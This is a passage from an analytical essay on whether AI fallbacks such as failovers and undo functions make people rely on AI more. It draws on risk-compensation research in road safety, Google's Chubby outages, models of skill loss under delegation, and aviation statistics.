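Safety work at first lowers the chance of survival because it makes a dangerous project worth attempting. If the lab had kept *C* at 1, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 would have raised the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. Because the lab raises *C* to 3, the chance falls to 47%, an offset of nearly 180%. The lab still gains by its own standards, because the value it expects rises from about 1.2 to 1.9. Once *C* reaches its limit, the lab can't take more risk in response to extra safety, so further safety work raises the chance of survival.

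Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and very few people would die in crashes. Making aircraft safer created an industry, and there were more crashes because people flew much more. But once people were flying about as much and as fast as they wanted, further improvements mostly made flying safer.

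The effect of safety work on survival depends on *k*. If the lab considers life without the AI as bad as a catastrophe, *k* is zero and the lab always sets *C* equal to *S*, unless it reaches the limit. The chance of survival then stays at about 37% however much safety work anyone does. The lab behaves as if it had Wilde's fixed target, but it is only weighing gains against dangers. If the lab considers life without the AI even worse than a catastrophe, *k* is negative and more safety work always raises the chance of survival.

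Overestimating safety work can make matters worse. Suppose *k* is 1 and the true amount of safety work is 2, but the lab believes it is 4. The lab then chooses a *C* of 3 instead of 1, which lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 22%.

In this model, more safety does harm only if danger was holding the lab back. If developers are already going almost as far and as fast as they would with no danger, they have little room to compensate. The model also leaves out competition between labs and the delay before a lab responds, during which everyone is safer. And it describes a lab deciding what to build and release. A firm deciding how much work to hand to an AI system faces a different choice. Its failures are usually smaller, and it can learn from one before the next.

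### Brakes, belts and helmets

The most direct test of Wilde's theory was done with taxi drivers in Munich in the 1980s. Antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can steer while braking hard, were still uncommon but had shown clear advantages on test tracks. Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without the brakes. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they were testing the theory's prediction that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run because drivers would become less cautious.

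The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vrolix reports that their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced someone to act quickly to avoid a collision. In another year of records from the same company, these taxis had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

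Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of people who chose different cars. However, the trial covered only professional drivers in one city, and taxi drivers have an unusually good reason to hurry. It found no significant difference, but it may have missed a small benefit.

Later studies of antilock brakes found similar behaviour. In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the road to the airport. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, which is about 13 metres closer at 80 km an hour. Delaney and Newstead studied Australian crashes from 1987 to 1998 and found that cars with antilock brakes had fewer collisions with other vehicles but ran off the road about 36% more often, and that the brakes made no difference to the overall risk of a crash.

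Some of the lost benefit may have causes other than risk-taking. On wet roads in five US states, Evans and Gerrish found that cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops quickly can be hit by one behind it that can't, even if both drivers behave as before. On dry roads, however, cars with antilock brakes ran into moving cars ahead 23% more often, which is harder to explain without some change in driving.

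A newer example is electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids and is now standard on most cars. Published studies report that it prevents several types of crash. In *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024) warn that these studies may overstate the benefit, because the people who chose to buy the system may differ from other drivers, and because drivers may adapt to it over many years. A study that follows drivers only briefly would miss slow compensation.

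Seat belts make it easier to separate protection from behaviour because they protect only people in cars. If belts make drivers more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but about 8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13% more among cyclists. They did not rule out that something other than the law caused the increase. Vrolix describes many other belt studies that found signs of compensation, but that part of the review is meant to summarise the evidence for it.

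Two experiments tested whether people drive differently when they wear a seat belt. Streff and Geller found that people who first drove a go-kart without a belt went faster after putting one on. In the Netherlands, Janssen asked drivers who normally went without a belt to wear one on a motorway. They drove faster, and in a follow-up they also tended to follow the car ahead more closely. These results show that belts can change how some people drive, but neither experiment measured deaths, so they don't show how much of the safety benefit is lost.

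The best evidence on deaths comes from US states that passed seat belt laws at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant support for risk compensation. The benefit was much smaller than the government's road safety agency had estimated. Compensation might explain part of that gap, but the official estimate may also have been too high.

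*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data and newer statistical methods. It found that laws allowing the police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in cars by 5 to 9%. Wearing a belt reduces the risk of death for someone in the front seat by 40 to 50%, but the laws had a much smaller effect because they don't change the behavior of people who already wore belts or who ignore the law. In most versions of the analysis, deaths outside cars did not change.

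However, when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to states with more people, they found in three of four versions of the analysis that deaths outside cars rose after states strengthened their laws. The evidence therefore rules out a large offset more convincingly than a small one.

People often cite NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, as an example of extreme compensation. Sobel and Nesbit reported strong signs of it in 2007. In a 2010 study quoted by Econlib, Pope and Tollison found that accidents per race rose after NASCAR made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint. Yet the restraint also almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. In a hypothetical case where a restraint makes serious injury in a crash 20 times rarer and drivers crash 20% more often, the extra crashes cancel only about 1% of the benefit. A visible change in behaviour can therefore offset very little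 of a safety gain.

Studies of bicycle helmets give risk compensation less support. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies, of which 18 did not support it, three had mixed results and two did support it. Ten found that people who wore helmets cycled more safely, but this may be because careful people are more likely to wear one. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Radun, Radun and colleagues, 2018) argues that a frequently cited experiment does not support its conclusion that cyclists compensate.

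The pandemic provided a test outside transport and sport. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used location data from mobile devices and the different dates of US state and county mask orders. After the orders, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often. The study did not measure how many people fell ill, so the net effect on transmission is unclear. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that any compensation was "at best partial".

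### When people compensate

If people always compensated, it would be hard to explain why taxi drivers with antilock brakes lost the whole benefit and most drivers with seat belts kept it. In a lecture in 2000, Hedlund, a specialist in injury prevention, set out four conditions that make compensation more likely:

- **Visibility:** people notice the protection, especially if they can feel it working.
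- **Effect:** it changes how a task feels, how well they can do it or how safe they think they are.
- **Motivation:** they have something to gain from behaving differently.
- **Control:** they are free to change what they do.

A Munich taxi driver met all four conditions. The driver could feel the brakes working, could stop better with them, earned more by finishing a trip sooner, and had nobody watching most of the time. Drivers in general have a lot of freedom because the police rarely enforce every rule. A seat belt is just as easy to notice as the brakes, but it doesn't help a car stop or turn.

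The four conditions help explain past results but are less useful for predicting new ones. Hedlund calls the combination a compensation index, but the conditions have no numerical values, so two people could apply them to the same device and disagree. Someone could also explain almost any result afterwards by changing their assumptions about what motivates people.

Lund and O'Neill suggested in 1986 that people compensate more for things that prevent accidents than for things that make accidents less harmful, and Sagberg and colleagues reached the same conclusion. A driver can feel better brakes immediately, while an airbag does nothing until a crash. But the NASCAR restraint prevents injuries rather than crashes, and crashes still rose. Racing drivers gain so much from going slightly faster that they may take more risk even when the added protection only helps in a crash.

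Peterson and colleagues found that injury claims rose for some car models after airbags became standard, and concluded that people drove these cars more aggressively. However, they found an increase in only two of the four periods they compared, and no effect in the other two. Other researchers have rejected their conclusion.

People can also respond to one safe habit by adopting another. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe a study in which delivery drivers met a safe driving goal whether or not they had chosen it, but those who had chosen it also began using their turn signals and seat belts more. Garza and colleagues think this was because they had a choice. They also mention that early in the pandemic, people who chose to wear masks outdoors kept further away from others than people without masks did. The mask wearers may already have been more cautious, so the study of drivers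 is better evidence.

Hedlund's conditions suggest that different AI fallbacks could affect risk-taking differently. An undo button is easy to see, so users may try something riskier because of it. A failover that works silently is harder to notice, although people who never see the service fail may still come to expect that it won't.

### Evidence for and against a fixed target

The best-known evidence for Wilde's theory comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, but accident rates returned to their earlier levels within about a year. Wilde interprets this as drivers taking great care because the roads felt more dangerous, then relaxing as they learned that the danger was smaller than they had thought. This is good evidence that people adjust their caution to the danger they perceive, but weaker evidence about whether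 they cancel out a lasting safety improvement, because the switch did not provide one.

In a Finnish study, researchers put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly selected road to make the edges easier to see at night, and compared it with 586 km of road without posts. People drove faster in the dark where there were posts, and accidents per kilometre did not fall. The accident rate may have risen, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia.

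But street lighting can make roads safer. Elvik reviewed studies of it, and Vrolix reports that they found an average of 64% fewer fatal accidents in the dark and 28% fewer accidents with injuries. About a fifth of the estimates showed an increase instead. If drivers everywhere returned to a fixed level of risk, lighting should not have had such a large average benefit, unless the improvement was temporary or people spent far more hours driving at night.

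Seat belt laws provide clearer evidence about whether safety gains last. Wilde's theory predicts that any benefit will fade as people discover that they are safer and adjust. Anderson and colleagues found that in states with strong belt laws, the reduction in deaths among people in cars grew from about 4% in the year the law began, which was not statistically significant, to about 8% after four or more years. These are deaths per mile driven, so Wilde's theory could still hold if people drove more, but the study shows no sign that they drove enough extra miles to cancel the benefit.

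Evans and Graham had already rejected risk homeostasis in 1991 after finding that US seat belt laws cut deaths among people in cars by about 8%, roughly what engineers had expected. They also found more deaths among motorcyclists, pedestrians and cyclists in states with weaker enforcement. Their study therefore gives some support to the idea that people partly offset safety gains by taking more risk, but it is evidence against the idea that they maintain a fixed target level of risk.

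Hoyes's *Risk homeostasis theory* reports simulator results in Wilde's favour. When the risk changed, people overcompensated on particular driving behaviours. But nobody can die in a simulator, so its users don't face the choice between getting somewhere faster and staying alive. Overcompensating on one behaviour also doesn't show that a driver's total risk has returned to its earlier level.

A deeper objection, from Elvik, is that Wilde does not explain in detail how people set their target level of risk or how anyone could measure it. Without a separate measurement of the target, no accident record could prove the theory wrong. If accidents stay the same after a safety measure, its defenders can say that people took more risk to return to their target, and if accidents fall, they can say that the target must have fallen too.

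There is good evidence that people in some settings offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk, and in a few cases, such as the Munich taxis, they may have offset all of it. The evidence does not show that people always return to the same level of risk. But a protection may not work as well in everyday use as it did on the test track, because people who notice it and have something to gain may behave differently.

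Wilde's advice to reward safety has better support than his theory that people have a target level of risk. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a review by McAfee and Winn in which every study found that incentives or feedback made workplaces safer, at least in the short term. Rewards can work whether or not workers have such a target. However, some workers respond to rewards by not reporting minor accidents.

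## The case that AI fallbacks would deepen dependence

The argument that fallbacks deepen dependence combines the two theories. Risk compensation suggests that people will hand more work to an AI system once its failures do less harm, and the levee effect suggests that they will be less prepared for the failures that remain.

A hypothetical translation agency shows how a fallback might deepen dependence. The agency delivers 100,000 words a day with the help of an AI system. Its 20 translators can each translate 2,000 words a day by hand, so it can still deliver 40,000 words a day when the AI is down. The agency then pays for a failover to a second AI provider, which makes outages a tenth as frequent.

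| Step | What happens at the agency | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Failures become rarer or milder | Outages come about once a year instead of nearly every month | The purpose of any fallback |
| Users see a more dependable system | Newer staff have never known it to fail | Both theories |
| They delegate more and practise less | Translators stop doing legal contracts by hand, and output rises to 150,000 words a day | Risk compensation for the extra delegation, the levee effect for the lost practice |
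| The organisation cuts staff, training and procedures to match | The agency stops replacing translators who leave, until eight remain | The levee effect |
| The remaining failures meet people less able to cope | Both providers go down, and eight translators who are out of practice manage 1,500 words each | The levee effect |

An outage now leaves the agency 138,000 words short each day, up from 60,000, or 2.3 times as many. Because outages are ten times rarer, the larger shortfall offsets only about 14% of the fallback's gain in expected losses avoided, and the agency should still expect to lose far less work to outages than before. But it can now do only 8% of its work without AI, down from 40%. A fallback can therefore deepen dependence even while it reduces expected losses, so the argument doesn't depend on all of the gain being lost.

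The translators never see the failover, so it does not meet Hedlund's visibility condition, though they do see an AI that is nearly always available. The manager who pays the second provider's bill knows about the failover, would save money by employing fewer translators, and is free to cut their number. Risk compensation may therefore be more likely among the people who decide on staffing than among those who use the AI.

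The agency's dependence can deepen without anyone there making a mistake. It is sensible to rely more on a system that has become more reliable, just as it is sensible for developers to build on a floodplain if they expect the government to protect it. The agency may also get into the same loop as a town behind a levee. With only eight translators left, an outage is so disruptive that a third AI provider is easily worth the money, and a third provider makes it easier to do without those eight translators.

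An undo function could start a similar chain. A human fallback fits the chain less well, unless it exists only in written plans. A manager who counts on staff to take over, but hasn't checked for years whether they can, may feel protected by an ability the staff have lost.

### A service that failed too rarely

The closest engineering case is Chubby, a service that programs inside Google use to coordinate. For example, it lets a program lock a shared resource so that two programs don't change it at once. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, explained that Chubby's designers cared more about availability and reliability than speed. Chubby has its own failover. An installation typically runs on five machines, and if the one in charge fails, the others elect a replacement.

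Burrows found that developers rarely thought about the chance of failure and tended to treat Chubby as though it were always available. One team built a system of hundreds of machines that started a recovery procedure lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby elected a new lead machine, though the change itself took 14 seconds in one typical installation. Google's remedies at the time included reviewing how teams planned to use Chubby and supplying software that shielded their programs from its outages.

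The problem was worst with the global version of Chubby, whose machines are in widely separated regions. It failed so rarely that teams began to build services on it as if it would never fail. When it did, their services failed too, and the public could see many of the outages.

Google's engineers responded by making Chubby less reliable on purpose. They set a target for its availability, and if it exceeds the target in a quarter, they take it down for a while. The outage exposes careless uses soon after teams add them, when they are easier to fix. Google's *Service Level Objectives* draws the general lesson that users build on the reliability they get, whatever the operator has promised.

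*SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes a second case at Google. Some servers let staff reach internal services from outside for testing. The support team promised only to respond within one business day, so the servers could be down for 48 hours before anyone had to look at them. Teams used them for experimental services anyway, and some of those services became critical. When the servers went down for a few hours, the outage caused widespread dismay.

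Google now blocks nearly all use of these servers for several hours every quarter, after a warning, and restores access quickly if something important breaks. The owners then get a list of the services that shouldn't be there, along with help moving them.

Both cases support the second and third steps of the argument. Teams saw a dependable system and relied on it more than its operators had promised it could support. Chubby is especially relevant because the protection that encouraged this reliance was a failover, and most of the teams had no reason to think about how it worked.

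The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from the company that ran the services and doesn't count how many teams relied on Chubby or how many would have relied on something less dependable. Google was also growing, so some of the new uses would have appeared anyway. Preventing over-reliance isn't the only reason to limit reliability. Google's *Embracing Risk* treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum mainly because extra reliability costs money and slows the release of new features.

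The cases also involve software that depends on other software, so nobody had to relearn a skill to reverse the dependence. Even so, when two services began storing far more data in Chubby than its designers had intended, moving the data elsewhere took about a year.

### A tipping point between skill and reliance

Two mathematical models from March 2026 deal with the part of the argument that Chubby leaves out, in which people lose the ability to do the work. In the first, by Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, a person faces a long series of similar tasks and either does each one or delegates it to an AI. Two quantities change over time:

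- *h*, the person's skill, from 0 to 1
- *p*, the share of tasks that the person delegates, from 0 to 1

The AI has a fixed skill, *a*, on the same scale. Skill changes at the rate

*h*(1 − *h*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *h*) − *Dph*]

and delegation changes at the rate

*κp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *h*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*) represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they do themselves, and they learn faster when they have more left to learn. The term *Dph* represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks people delegate (*p*) and their level of skill (*h*). *D* sets how strong forgetting is compared with learning.

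The second equation compares the average errors of the person and the AI, each measured as the square of the distance from perfect skill. Delegation rises when the person's error is larger, which makes the bracket positive, and falls when the AI's is larger. *κ* sets how quickly people respond. The factors *h*(1 − *h*) and *p*(1 − *p*) keep *h* and *p* between 0 and 1 by slowing their changes near those limits.

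If people never changed how much they delegated, each level of delegation would lead to a single level of skill. With *D* at 2, someone who always delegated 20% of tasks would end up with a skill of about 0.67, whatever skill they started with. But once delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes, in which the person either has full skill and delegates nothing or delegates everything and has no skill left.

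The results below use Huang and Vishnoi's standard settings for forgetting and speed of response (*D* = 2 and *κ* = 3).

| AI skill | Person's skill at the start | Share delegated at the start | Where the person ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | Full skill, no delegation |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 30% | No skill, full delegation |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 10% | No skill, full delegation |

In the first two rows, the same person with the same AI reaches opposite outcomes because of different early habits. The person in the second row does better at first because the AI makes smaller errors than they would. Someone without AI would eventually have become better than it at the task, but this person delegates so much that they never get enough practice to do so.

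The boundary between the two outcomes is a curve, and its position is easiest to calculate for a person exactly as skilled as the AI. Such a person has no reason to change how much they delegate, so everything depends on whether learning outweighs forgetting. The two balance when (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) = *Dpa*, which gives a tipping point of

*p* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − (1 − *D*)*a*)

With *D* at 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the tipping point is 0.33. A person who delegates less than a third of their tasks gains skill, overtakes the AI and then delegates even less, while someone who delegates more loses skill, falls behind and delegates even more. If AI skill is 0.8, the tipping point falls to 0.11. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more skilled AI never raises the boundary, whatever the person's skill, and that the region leading to high skill shrinks to nothing as AI skill approaches 1.

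Huang and Vishnoi do not model fallbacks, but their definition of AI skill suggests what effect a fallback would have. They measure skill by the AI's average error across tasks, so anything that prevents or reduces errors raises it. Suppose an AI has a skill of 0.8 when it works, but an outage ruins 10% of the tasks delegated to it. Its effective skill is then only about 0.63. A failover that cuts the share of ruined tasks to 1% raises effective skill to about 0.78 and lowers the tipping point from 23% to 13%.

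By the same calculation, a failover would hardly matter if outages ruined just 1% of tasks to begin with. Cutting that to 0.1% would lower the tipping point only from about 13% to 11%. An undo function could do more, because even an AI that never goes down makes mistakes. For an AI with a skill of 0.5, an undo function that halved its average error would lower the tipping point from 33% to 21%.

A fallback may also lead people to overestimate the AI itself. Huang and Vishnoi found that overestimating the AI widens the range of conditions that lead to low skill, because people delegate according to how good they believe the AI is. In a version of the model where AI improves over time, that range can expand to include someone who was on course to stay skilled. Penalizing delegation makes high skill more likely.

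The two outcomes mostly still occurred when Huang and Vishnoi changed the assumptions, though many of these checks were simulations, not proofs. For example, if people can learn by studying the AI's work, those who delegate everything keep some skill but still end up worse than the AI.

The model is stylised, and Huang and Vishnoi did not fit it to data on real people. It also has no stable outcome in which someone delegates some tasks and keeps doing others, although many people seem to use AI that way. One reason is that people in the model care only about how well each task turns out. A person who does some of the work because they enjoy it, or because an employer requires it, might keep delegating only some tasks for years.

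### Human ability when the AI never fails

Park and colleagues built the second model, which includes AI failures directly. With the same letters as before, human ability changes at the rate

*α*(*h* + 0.01)(1 − *h*)(1 − *p*) − *βhp*

and delegation changes at the rate

*γ*(*a* − *h*)*p*(1 − *p*) + *δp*²(1 − *p*)

The first term in the equation for ability is again learning, and *βhp* is forgetting. The important difference is that people need some ability in order to learn more. The 0.01 stands for what education or training can restore when almost no ability is left. If everyone stopped using AI, someone at half ability would relearn about 25 times faster than someone at zero. In the equation for delegation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when they see others delegating. The constants *α*, *β*, *γ* and *δ* set the strength of learning, forgetting, the response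 to the AI's advantage, and social pressure.

As in the first model, the equations have two stable outcomes, one with full ability and one with none. Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps. At each step, newcomers replace 2% of the people and start with the population's average ability, so a decline passes from one generation to the next. In some steps the AI is unavailable and people must do the work themselves. The results below are for an AI capability of 0.9.

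| Share of steps when the AI is unavailable | Average human ability at the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.127 |
| 5% | 0.160 |
| 12% | 0.208 |
| 20% | 0.278 |
| 25% | 0.346 |

People end up 2.7 times as able when the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time as when it never fails. A failover would make failures rarer, which would move people up the table toward less ability.

But the table shows only how able people are to work without AI, not how much harm the failures do. Suppose the harm from each failure is proportional to the ability people lack. If a failover cuts the AI's downtime from 25% to 5%, failures become a fifth as common, but each does about 28% more harm because people are less able to cope. The lost ability then cancels only about 7% of the reduction in harm that the failover would otherwise bring. The model therefore supports the claim that fallbacks make people less able to work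 without AI, but it doesn't imply that a failover does more harm than good.

People can also get practice without outages. In related simulations, Park and colleagues required people to do 20% of their tasks without AI. Average ability rose from 0.159 to 0.305, nearly as high as with an AI that is down a quarter of the time. An organisation could in principle have both a good failover and able staff, but it would have to keep paying for practice that it seldom seemed to need.

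Park and colleagues find that ability drops sharply as AI improves. With the AI down 5% of the time, average ability is 0.594 at an AI capability of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They put the threshold for this drop at about 0.85. From benchmark scores, they estimate that GPT-4 roughly reached it in March 2023 and that later models are well past it, though they note that benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in real work.

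Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis". They chose rates of forgetting that match published studies of skill loss, but those studies don't show that ability collapses at a threshold. The model fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries well, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. They acknowledge that this fit cannot establish cause, since other changes, such as curriculum reforms, could also have affected the scores.

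Neither model includes people changing their behavior because a fallback exists. Park and colleagues' equation for delegation leaves out how often the AI fails, so people in their model delegate as readily to an AI that is down a quarter of the time as to one that is never down. Outages help only by forcing people to practice. Huang and Vishnoi's model can represent a fallback only indirectly, through its effect on the AI's average error. The models explain how delegation could erode skill, but they don't show that a fallback would make people delegate more.

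### Why an organisation might use up its spare capacity

The fourth step, in which the agency lets its translators go, depends on what managers do with the safety they have gained. David Woods and others in resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with surprises, have popularised a rule of thumb called the law of stretched systems. It holds that organisations run every system close to its limits. When an improvement creates some slack, they soon use it to do more work or to work faster.

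For the translation agency, this would mean that the failover doesn't stay in reserve for long. Managers would use it to promise shorter deadlines and take on more clients, until ordinary business depended on both providers. Unlike risk compensation, this doesn't require anyone to feel safer, only that managers are under pressure to produce more and see unused capacity. But the idea is a generalisation from experience and doesn't estimate how much slack organisations use up or how fast, so it can't predict how much of the failover's protection would be offset.

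A related argument about backups comes from nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that such efforts could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes passages that describe three ways this could happen.

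One problem with adding backups is that a new part can bring down all the others. Sagan's example is a jet engine that catches fire and destroys the rest of the aircraft, and he assumes that 40% of engine failures are like this. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, and the plane can fly on any engine that still works, a plane with one engine has a 1% chance of crashing. A second engine cuts this to about 0.8%, but a third raises it to about 1.2% because it is one more engine that could catch fire.

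AI failovers could have a similar weakness, since the software that switches between providers can fail too. Burrows reports that Chubby's failover code ran much less often than the rest of the system and produced many bugs. This design problem would exist even if nobody relied on the AI more than before.

People can also do less because they expect others to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. Two employees who both check an AI system's work may each be less careful because they know the other is checking too. Adding a second engine doesn't make the first less reliable in this way, so calculations that treat people like engine parts will overestimate how much safety an extra person adds.

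Sagan's third mechanism, overcompensation, is the closest to risk compensation. An organisation that feels safer pushes to produce more, which uses up some or all of the added safety. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in unusually cold weather. The joint that failed had two O-rings so that the second would hold if the first leaked.

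The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company responsible for the rocket, worried about how the cold would affect the first seal. Four senior managers there supported a delay. According to Sagan, all four changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. They didn't consider that the cold could stiffen both seals.

If Sagan is right, a backup helped persuade people to take a risk they would otherwise have refused. But the official investigation stressed pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept risky launches as normal under its own rules. These explanations could all be partly true, so Challenger shows how a backup can affect a decision but not how often this happens.

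Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had warned that adding guards could make sites less safe, but had not shown that it would. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The group does best with two guards, at 84%, and is useless with six. Bunn changed one assumption: each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The group then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. If each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by only 5%, the group's effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and stays there.

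No public data showed which version was closest to the truth. AI fallbacks present the same difficulty, because a small change in how strongly people respond can determine whether another layer of protection is worth having. Bunn suggested measuring the response in exercises, such as the mock attacks that nuclear sites already held.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated all three mechanisms at a guarded site. Failures that spread to the whole system could make extra guards counterproductive, mainly because each new guard might be working for the attackers. Shirking wasted effort and made those failures worse. Overcompensation alone did not make the extra guards backfire, but it left the site in a state where a shared failure could easily do serious damage. Similarly, the translation agency's extra delegation does little harm as long as either provider is working, but it makes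 an outage that hits both far more damaging.

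## The case that fallbacks make reliance on AI safer

The translation agency's failover left it able to do only 8% of its work without AI, but also cut the work it could expect to lose to outages by about three-quarters. People who favour fallbacks give more weight to reducing lost work than to keeping the ability to work without AI, and they doubt that having a fallback has to weaken that ability.

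### A ceiling on delegation

Any offset below 100% leaves people safer than before, and research on road safety mostly found offsets well below that. Delegation to AI is also capped at 100% of a firm's work. Suppose a firm delegates 40% of its work and then buys a failover that makes outages ten times rarer. Even if it then delegated everything, its exposure would be only 2.5 times as large, which would cancel about 17% of the gain. The whole gain would be cancelled only if growth in the firm or more harm per failure multiplied the loss by another four.

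The ceiling is much less reassuring when the fallback is weak. If an undo function only halves the harm from AI errors, the same move from 40% to full delegation would leave the firm with 25% more expected harm than it started with.

Adding up expected losses one firm at a time can also mislead. When one translation agency goes down, its clients can send their work to another. But if every agency relies on the same two AI providers and both fail at once, no agency can take the work. One outage that stops ten agencies is therefore worse than ten outages that stop one agency each, even if the same amount of translation is lost. The overlapping outages of September 2026 make this a reasonable worry, though they are weak evidence of how often it would happen.

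### More flights and fewer deaths

Counting only losses also leaves out what people gain from relying on something more. RAND, a research organisation, argues that the value of AI to a country will depend on how much of the benefit remains after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that standard, a fallback that leads to more accidents could still be worthwhile if it also leads to enough extra useful work.

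Aviation has done better than that, since flying has grown while total deaths have fallen. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board, compared with an average of 198 deaths a year for 2021–2025. The rate of fatal accidents has still improved, from one in every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

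The worst year for aviation safety was 1972, when 2,389 people died in 75 airliner accidents, according to Aviation Safety Network figures in SlashGear's *Why 1972 Was The Worst Year In Aviation Safety*. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists 12 fatal accidents in 2025, with 420 deaths on board and 33 on the ground. Its figures come from the same network's database, which uses a wider definition than IATA's. Cirium's *Flying safer than ever* reports that the number of passengers killed has roughly halved every ten years for three decades.

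Figures for commercial jets in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) allow a rough estimate of the offset. Between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, departures rose by 22% and the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60%. With no increase in flights, the number of fatal accidents would also have fallen by 60%, but it fell by about 50%. Even if better safety caused all the extra flights, the offset was therefore about 15% of the gain. Boeing leaves out the Air India crash of 2025 because its cause was still undetermined, but including it would hardly change the result.

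Over a longer period, the drop in the risk of flying is too large for any plausible growth in air travel to offset. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Boardings would have had to grow 39-fold to keep deaths constant.

Fares fell and incomes rose over the same decades, so these figures do not show that safety caused the growth in flying. Backups alone did not make flying safe either, and Barnett also credits extensive training and the work of regulators and accident investigators. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, yet passengers in the countries with the weakest safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the countries with the strongest. A firm that pays for a second AI provider gets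 a backup, but not the training and investigation that accompany backups in aviation.

Aircraft also mostly fail one at a time, while an outage at an AI provider can cut off every customer at once. The closest equivalent in aviation is interference with satellite navigation, because many aircraft in an area rely on the same signals. IATA says that reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025. It says backup systems help aircraft fly safely when jamming happens, but it still wants governments to stop it.

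The comparison with aviation also concerns deaths rather than dependence. Hardly anyone could now cross the Atlantic by ship at short notice, and few people mind, because flying works. Defenders of fallbacks can fairly say that losing the old way of doing something isn't always harmful. But passengers can fly safely without knowing how to sail, whereas a translator who can no longer translate a contract will also struggle to spot the AI's mistakes in one.

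### If dependence grows anyway

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and argue that people can remain in control of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They use the word to mean a system's capacity to deal with harm, built up beforehand to reduce the damage when something goes wrong.

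Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. Three are "no regret" policies that should help however AI develops: protecting democratic institutions, building technical knowledge in government, and direct measures such as early warning systems and incident reporting. The fourth group includes promoting competition and releasing models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while being ready to change course. A failover falls partly into the fourth group because it works only if several companies offer AI systems good enough to replace one another.

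If people will depend on AI whether or not there are fallbacks, a fallback can only help. For example, the translation agency might have ten one-day outages a year without a failover and one with it.

| Agency | Words lost per outage | Words lost per year | Work it can do without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less dependent, no failover | 60,000 | 600,000 | 40% |
| More dependent, no failover | 138,000 | 1,380,000 | 8% |
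| More dependent, with failover | 138,000 | 138,000 | 8% |

If competition would have pushed the agency into deeper dependence anyway, the failover saves it more than 1.2 million words a year and causes no additional loss of ability.

If the levee argument is right, an agency is unlikely to stay in the second row for long. With an outage nearly every month, clients would complain and managers would keep more translators, who would get regular practice. Frequent failures can limit dependence, much as frequent floods kept WetTown away from its river. The case for fallbacks is therefore only as strong as the claim that dependence would grow just as much without them.

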